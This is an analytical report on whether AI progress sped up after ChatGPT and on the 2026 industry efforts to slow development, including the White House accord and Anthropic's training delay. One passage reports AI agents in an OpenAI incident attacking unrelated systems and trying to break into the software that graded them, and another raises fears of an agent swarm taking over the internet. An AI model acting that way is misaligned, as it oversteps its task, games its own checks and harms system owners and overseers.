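On the first score, where lower is better, the bent line's lead of 5.2 favours it over a straight line by about 13 to 1. A stricter score, the Bayesian information criterion, favours it by less than 6 to 1. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, and the bent line scored better in about 90% of them on the first score and 80% on the second. By a conventional significance test, a straight trend would produce an improvement in fit this large about 3% of the time. The true chance is probably a little higher, because Epoch AI tried 5,000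 possible dates for the bend and kept the best.

The index probably did speed up, but the change came in April 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. If the line has to change slope at the launch, on 30 November 2022, the sum of the squared gaps falls only from 237 to 221. The AIC is then 49.6, worse than for a straight line, and chance alone would reduce the squared gaps by that much about a third of the time. The estimated pace rises from 6.8 points a year to 12.1, but the 95% range for the change runs from a slowdown of 6 points a year to a speedup of 17.

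The range is so wide because only four of the 17 models came out before ChatGPT, all within 14 weeks of one another. A change at the launch date would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the pace had risen from 6.8 points a year to about 18. In the earlier ChatGPT example, a boom raised the growth of effective compute from fourfold to fivefold a year. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, such a boom would add only about one point a year, a tenth of the rise the test could detect.

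Public models hardly improved during the first year and a half of the race. By Epoch AI's latest scores, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was only 2.6 points ahead of GPT-4, released 14 months earlier, and the uncertainty on either model's score is larger than that gap. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, so the race can't explain how good GPT-4 was. Because progress slowed after GPT-4's large jump, the later return to the normal pace looks like an acceleration.

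### Time horizons

METR's measure shows a similar change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on software tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

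In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 110 days. That is shorter than the long-run trend but longer than the 89 days METR had found ten months earlier. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't prove that growth has slowed, but they give no sign that progress in public models sped up again in 2026.

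The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, which puts most of the change in 2025. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, while *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, dates it to February or March 2024.

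Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's original estimates, the horizon of the best public model rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The best models therefore passed through the easier range at the same time as progress seems to have sped up.

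But growth stayed fast after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. METR's range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days. Even 182 days is slightly shorter than the doubling time of 198 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task affect the trend less than they affect any single model's time horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty, the doubling times changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. METR also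 corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Its older set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it was of little use for the best models of 2026.

### Faster at what?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted scores on four measures up to six months ahead. It found that progress had sped up on the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions unlike those labs train them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison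 might have missed a speedup there.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Labs can train models directly on such problems, and progress elsewhere may have been slower. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two that led its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

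Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured and 41 times those Google measured. The task lengths OpenAI measured also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a strong objection to using the chart to predict what AI will do at work, but weaker evidence about whether progress sped up after 2022, because the companies' data cover only a few recent months.

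Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such measures because nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. Stretching the upper end of a scale can turn a straight line into an accelerating one, and squeezing it can do the opposite, so a bend in a single index is weak evidence of a speed-up. Bends in three differently built measures within the same year are harder to dismiss, although all three measures depend heavily on coding and mathematics.

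### Compute, cost and algorithms

More training compute doesn't explain the faster progress. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. GPT-5, released almost two and a half years after GPT-4, used about three times as much as GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, but even the top of that range means compute grew 2.6-fold a year, compared with 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

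The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which keeps the record fairly close to the old trend. But Epoch AI reached that figure by averaging two very different guesses about how much reinforcement learning xAI did. GPT-5 also scored higher than Grok 4 on the index with about an eighth of the compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. A model just under that limit in mid-2026 would have used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 did more than three years earlier, so compute would have grown at most 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's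 estimate of fivefold yearly growth for frontier training runs may therefore be too high for Anthropic's models.

The extra money may still have had an effect, because final training runs use only a small part of a lab's compute. Labs could have put the new chips into experiments, which outsiders can't count. Figures on total compute spending don't help much. Epoch AI reports that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but Anthropic's series starts in 2023, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

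Training cost is also a poor test of whether progress sped up, because the 3.5-fold yearly growth rate is an average for the whole period and companies disclose few actual costs. Amodei, for example, said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Compute per run grew faster than cost, so the price of compute must have fallen by about 30% a year, a decline that ChatGPT did not cause.

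Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but nobody has shown that algorithms began improving faster after 2022. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year, twice the older estimate. They describe their result as consistent with earlier work, so the difference probably comes from method and measurement error. MIRI's much higher figures are for catching up with existing capabilities, so they don't help answer whether progress sped up.

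Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from models' benchmark scores and compute. If a new model matches an old one's score using a sixth of the compute, its algorithms are six times as efficient. When outsiders overestimate the new model's compute, as Kaplan says they do with Claude, they underestimate algorithmic progress. Some compute figures are also inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute this way, so GPT-4o can't be used to test whether scores rose faster than compute.

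### Reasoning models and AI researchers

The most likely cause of the 2024 bend is the arrival of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's April 2026 report, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The first big jump on the index came in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous record, more than a year's progress at the old pace. Epoch AI's test for a bend allows a change of slope but no sudden jump, so the fitted line has to steepen before September to match the jump. This may be why the best-fitting date for the bend was April.

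*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports this explanation. It measured how well models answer questions without writing out any reasoning first. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 can answer questions this way that take people about three minutes, and that time has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. If extra chips and staff had made models better at everything, this growth should have sped up too.

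Reasoning models don't explain all of the speedup, though. The best models without reasoning gained 8.8 points in the nine and a half months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, at four or five times their pace in the previous 14 months. Several models without written reasoning are also on the faster line in the LessWrong post on METR's trend. Some of this could be recovery from the lull of 2023. Labs were also doing more reinforcement learning in general, and the first money from the race was arriving.

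If models without reasoning had kept improving at about six points a year, the index would have reached roughly 144 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, a level the old trend would have reached about three years later. If rivalry brought reasoning models forward by even half a year, that would matter far more than ChatGPT's hurried launch, for which the estimates were in weeks.

But there isn't much evidence that it did. OpenAI seems to have had the method behind o1 working within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and DeepSeek's low training cost for R1 suggests that other developers didn't need billions of dollars to copy it. OpenAI may still have needed many expensive experiments to find the method. The gain may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and labs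 can no longer scale it up so quickly. In that case, reasoning models would have raised AI capabilities over a few years without permanently changing their growth rate.

The evidence for a second speedup in 2026 comes mostly from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. (Amodei dates the faster progress only from about summer 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).)

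Public models alone don't clearly show that AI progress sped up. In mid-August 2026 the best public model stood at 162.5, below the 164.5 given by extending Epoch AI's line for reasoning models. Anthropic's public models fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in pace afterwards. Including unreleased models rules out a jump alone, but dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits METR's data quite well.

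METR saw confidential figures on training compute and staff, so it could separate the causes better than outsiders can, but it says much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. A single developer would have benefited from that part as much as several rivals.

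### When the race's money would show up

If competition speeds up AI progress by raising spending, the effect should appear after a delay. Data centres take one to two years to build, so a company that reacted to ChatGPT in early 2023 would have opened new ones between early 2024 and early 2025. Training and release would add several more months, so the first models trained in them would have appeared between about mid-2024 and late 2025. Because capital spending rose sharply only in 2024, most of the new capacity would have come into use in 2025 or later.

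Some spending takes effect faster, because a lab can install new chips in an existing building, or outbid other customers for rented ones, within months. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI could therefore have paid for experiments in 2023 that led to o1.

So the effect of the race overlaps with both other explanations. The earliest spending could have contributed to the bend in 2024, and the much larger spending of 2024 and 2025 came around the time Anthropic's progress began to speed up. More chips would make research faster whether people or AI systems ran the experiments. But data-centre spending should raise scores gradually and for every kind of model, while o1-mini's score was a sudden jump by one kind, which is evidence against data centres as the main cause of the 2024 bend. This is weaker evidence about 2026, when labs had many more chips and more capable AI researchers to use them.

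The race could also have had a large effect without changing the trend in compute. Frontier developers could keep that trend going only by spending several times more each year, and investors might have refused to fund this without a popular product or a rival to beat. Suppose that rivalry kept training spending growing 3.5-fold a year from 2023, and that it would otherwise have grown twofold. If chips and algorithms improved at the same rates either way, effective compute would grow 30-fold a year with the race and 17-fold without it. After three years, the industry would be about seven months ahead of where it would have been without the race, but its compute would still be on its pre-ChatGPT trend.

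## The 2026 attempt to slow down

The second half of 2026 is a good test of whether rivalry keeps AI companies from slowing down. Employees, and then the heads of the leading labs, said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Within weeks several companies had promised to allow outside inspectors and improve their safety controls, but no company or government limited how fast the whole industry could develop AI. Rivalry was one reason, and the others were antitrust law, politics and disagreement about the danger.

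### From a staff letter to the White House

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to press coverage collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Endorsing it committed them to little, because the request went to the government. Days earlier, nearly every large technology company had signed a letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed it after a short delay, but Anthropic didn't. The two letters OpenAI backed are in tension, because a slowdown is harder to enforce when anyone can download a strong model and improve it.

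A security incident at OpenAI that summer had a more direct effect. A swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, in what became known as the Hugging Face hack, and tried to break into the software that graded them. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. Competition did not prevent a leading lab from pausing when it had a concrete reason to.

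In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for the industry to slow down, the incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its commitments. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

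*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement looked hard to reach. The meeting followed resignations and warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also so short of chips after launching GPT-6 Astra that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A research pause would have freed chips for customers, so OpenAI may have had less to lose from one than it seemed.

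By 12 September, Altman had said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon said they supported pacing too.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

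Gan argues that an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly differs from an agreement to raise prices, though the two look much alike to a customer. US Justice Department guidance already calls for weighing the benefits of some joint standards against their harm to competition, and a rule on the pace of research need not cover prices or output. Gan doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

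On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats
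- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. The accord has no penalties, leaves legislation for later and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres that day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). If the day's announcements changed when advanced AI will arrive, they probably brought it sooner.

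### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic made its own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would also limit the pace of AI development. As part of that limit, companies would have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable new model to make future models more capable, and a regulator could extend the wait.

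Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei thinks even this is enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor as soon as it exists.

annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, and that nobody use that version for anything but safety testing until a waiting period ends. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90. The developer could train the next version during the wait. If training had to stop, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate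 unused, allowing a sudden jump in capabilities later.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if this work isn't finished, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

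OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to set common safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it may exceed human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) presents this as an echo of Amodei's call. But OpenAI would not have to act on an industry-wide principle until its rivals accepted it, whereas Anthropic had already postponed a training run.

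But eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring AI capability across the industry by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Companies would struggle to agree on a speed limit without a common measure like this. Amodei also credited OpenAI with assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer, before Anthropic's new proposals.

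### Who objected

David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, complained in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Other critics, including the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

Chinese coverage was divided. 爱范儿 described postponing the training run as a sacrifice for a company competing with OpenAI and Google. InfoQ's headline came from a user who hoped Google would crush Anthropic and OpenAI. Another user it quoted thought Anthropic wanted a federal charter to protect it from competition, and that OpenAI wanted a freeze before its money ran out. InfoQ itself saw a dilemma, since a company may neglect safety if it keeps its pace but lose its lead if it slows down.

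Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that developers were also accusing Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects. Suspicion about motives is more reasonable for the proposed law than for the delay. A law can entrench a company that already meets its requirements, but a company that postpones its own next model is unlikely to win customers by doing so.

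### How much time the measures gain

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which fully automates AI research, and AI that beats top experts and can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock have also estimated the effect of waiting periods.

| Measure | Estimate by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | Lifland | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
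| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks for the AI researcher, 4 weeks for AI that beats top experts |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for the AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for AI that beats top experts |

Postponing the training run gains so little because the researchers keep working. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, six weeks of research gives the later run about 23% more effective compute than it would have had in November. That is about half the growth in effective compute that Epoch AI's figures imply for six weeks. The chips that would have trained the model can also run experiments in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

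A waiting period gains more because it applies repeatedly. At any moment, the AI systems helping with research are 14 days older than they could have been. If better models double the speed of research every three months, using a model that is 14 days older makes research about 10% slower. If they double it every month, research is 28% slower. The wait therefore slows research more as progress speeds up, which would explain why Lifland's estimate for the later milestone is twice as long.

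Gould and Bostock estimate delays more than twice as long as the waits, and somewhat longer than Lifland's for AI that beats top experts. Such estimates depend on the milestone, how much each new model speeds up research, and how many models have to wait. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's pledge covers only models that advance the frontier, so its real effect is probably smaller than the table suggests.

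The pledge also comes from only one company. If the runner-up is a month behind, the leader can delay the frontier by at most a month, however long it waits. Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, like the one Larsen and Dean think would gain about a year.

### One lab's restraint

Gan's model of the takeoff period illustrates how little one lab can do alone. The table shows what happens when one of three labs restrains itself and the other two choose their best response. The months come from the model's formula, given earlier.

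| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Rivals finish the takeoff period in | Chance of catastrophe | If all three labs had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 69 months, 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 33 months, 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 28 months, 52% |

Without any restraint, all three labs finish in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops its research, the other two slow down a little because they are then competing mainly with each other, but they finish only about two months later.

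With Gan's inputs, a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' pace, and if the prize for winning were smaller, they would speed up. A six-week delay to one run is a slight slowdown.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord. If the accord's audits led every lab to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its chips, the labs would put all the remaining 75% into research, and the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to just under 16. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but the same safety work combined with a common rule on research would cut it to 4%. No real company would stop serving customers to do this, and the model leaves out the revenue it would lose. It is more believable that labs may trade some of their extra safety for speed. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would give up between a quarter and a third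 of the safety gain to go faster.

### When a slowdown can hold

Unlike Gan's labs, the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, so one can slow down and see whether the other follows. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, as a fraction of the fastest possible pace of AI development. Once AI gets ahead of it, both firms face a danger, λ, of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the size of the danger:

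| Danger | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or slowing to the pace of safety work |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only slowing down |

The middle range exists only because a rival's progress hurts a firm (β > 0). In most of that range, both firms would be better off slowing down together, but if each expects the other to race, both race.

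If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that a leader can lose little by slowing down first, even if the rival never does, which gives it some reason to try.

If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, a firm that secretly breaks a shared slowdown builds a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the delay. With g at 0.5 and a six-month delay, it gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who would reveal a firm's internal progress before deployment. The promise Altman matched in September could therefore help a later agreement on speed, though it slows nobody down now. But rivals would need to learn what the evaluators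 find, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that companies will resist sharing this.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks rivalry can also spread restraint, through what he calls the race to the top. He argues that a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff, customers and good publicity, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. His evidence comes from hiring. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

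This is one executive's account, and it includes no specific practices, dates or numbers, so outsiders can't check whether the companies would have changed anyway. It is plausible because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom had signed the July letter. Events in autumn 2026 also partly fit the account. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within days, and the White House accord then called for outside auditors or evaluators at all six companies.

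Rivals adopted a kind of inspection, which takes some staff time but doesn't slow research. They copied nothing that would have delayed them by months. Recruits may favor a lab that lets inspectors in, but it is less clear that they would favor one that falls behind, because many of them also want to work on the best models. Anthropic's influence on its rivals also depends partly on its lead, which Amodei admits speeds up the field.

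### What stood in the way

Amodei recommends that every company wait 60–90 days, while Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a 14-day wait. The difference is a rough measure of how much delay rivalry prevented. If every company had waited 60–90 days instead of 14, Lifland's estimates imply that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about six weeks later, and AI that beats top experts two and a half to four months later. These are upper limits on the effect of rivalry, because Anthropic called its wait an experiment, and a company might start with a short one even without competitors.

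Antitrust law made it hard for companies to agree on speed, but it did not stop any company from acting alone. Customers sued over public statements of support, so executives had good reason not to discuss timetables in private. The government could have removed this obstacle, and it met with the heads of the main American labs on 29 September, but it chose a voluntary accord that did not limit the speed of development. Trump had earlier delayed an AI order because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, so rivalry between states probably mattered more than rivalry between companies.

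There is little sign that a lack of money kept companies from slowing down. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after a record share sale, when it could easily afford to wait. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges worried some start-ups that buy from the two companies. This was a drawback for the companies, but apparently not a large one.

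Beliefs about the danger seem to have mattered most. Amodei writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. The rivalry was no weaker in 2026 than in 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI were both more willing to stop a training run after AI progress had sped up and a swarm had misbehaved.

The people who want a slowdown also disagree about how long it should last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would stop AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international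 deal. This disagreement would remain even if American labs stopped competing with each other.

A cleaner test may come in January 2027. If Anthropic's security and alignment work is unfinished by then and a rival has released a better model, the company will have to choose between the longer delay it has promised and its place at the frontier.
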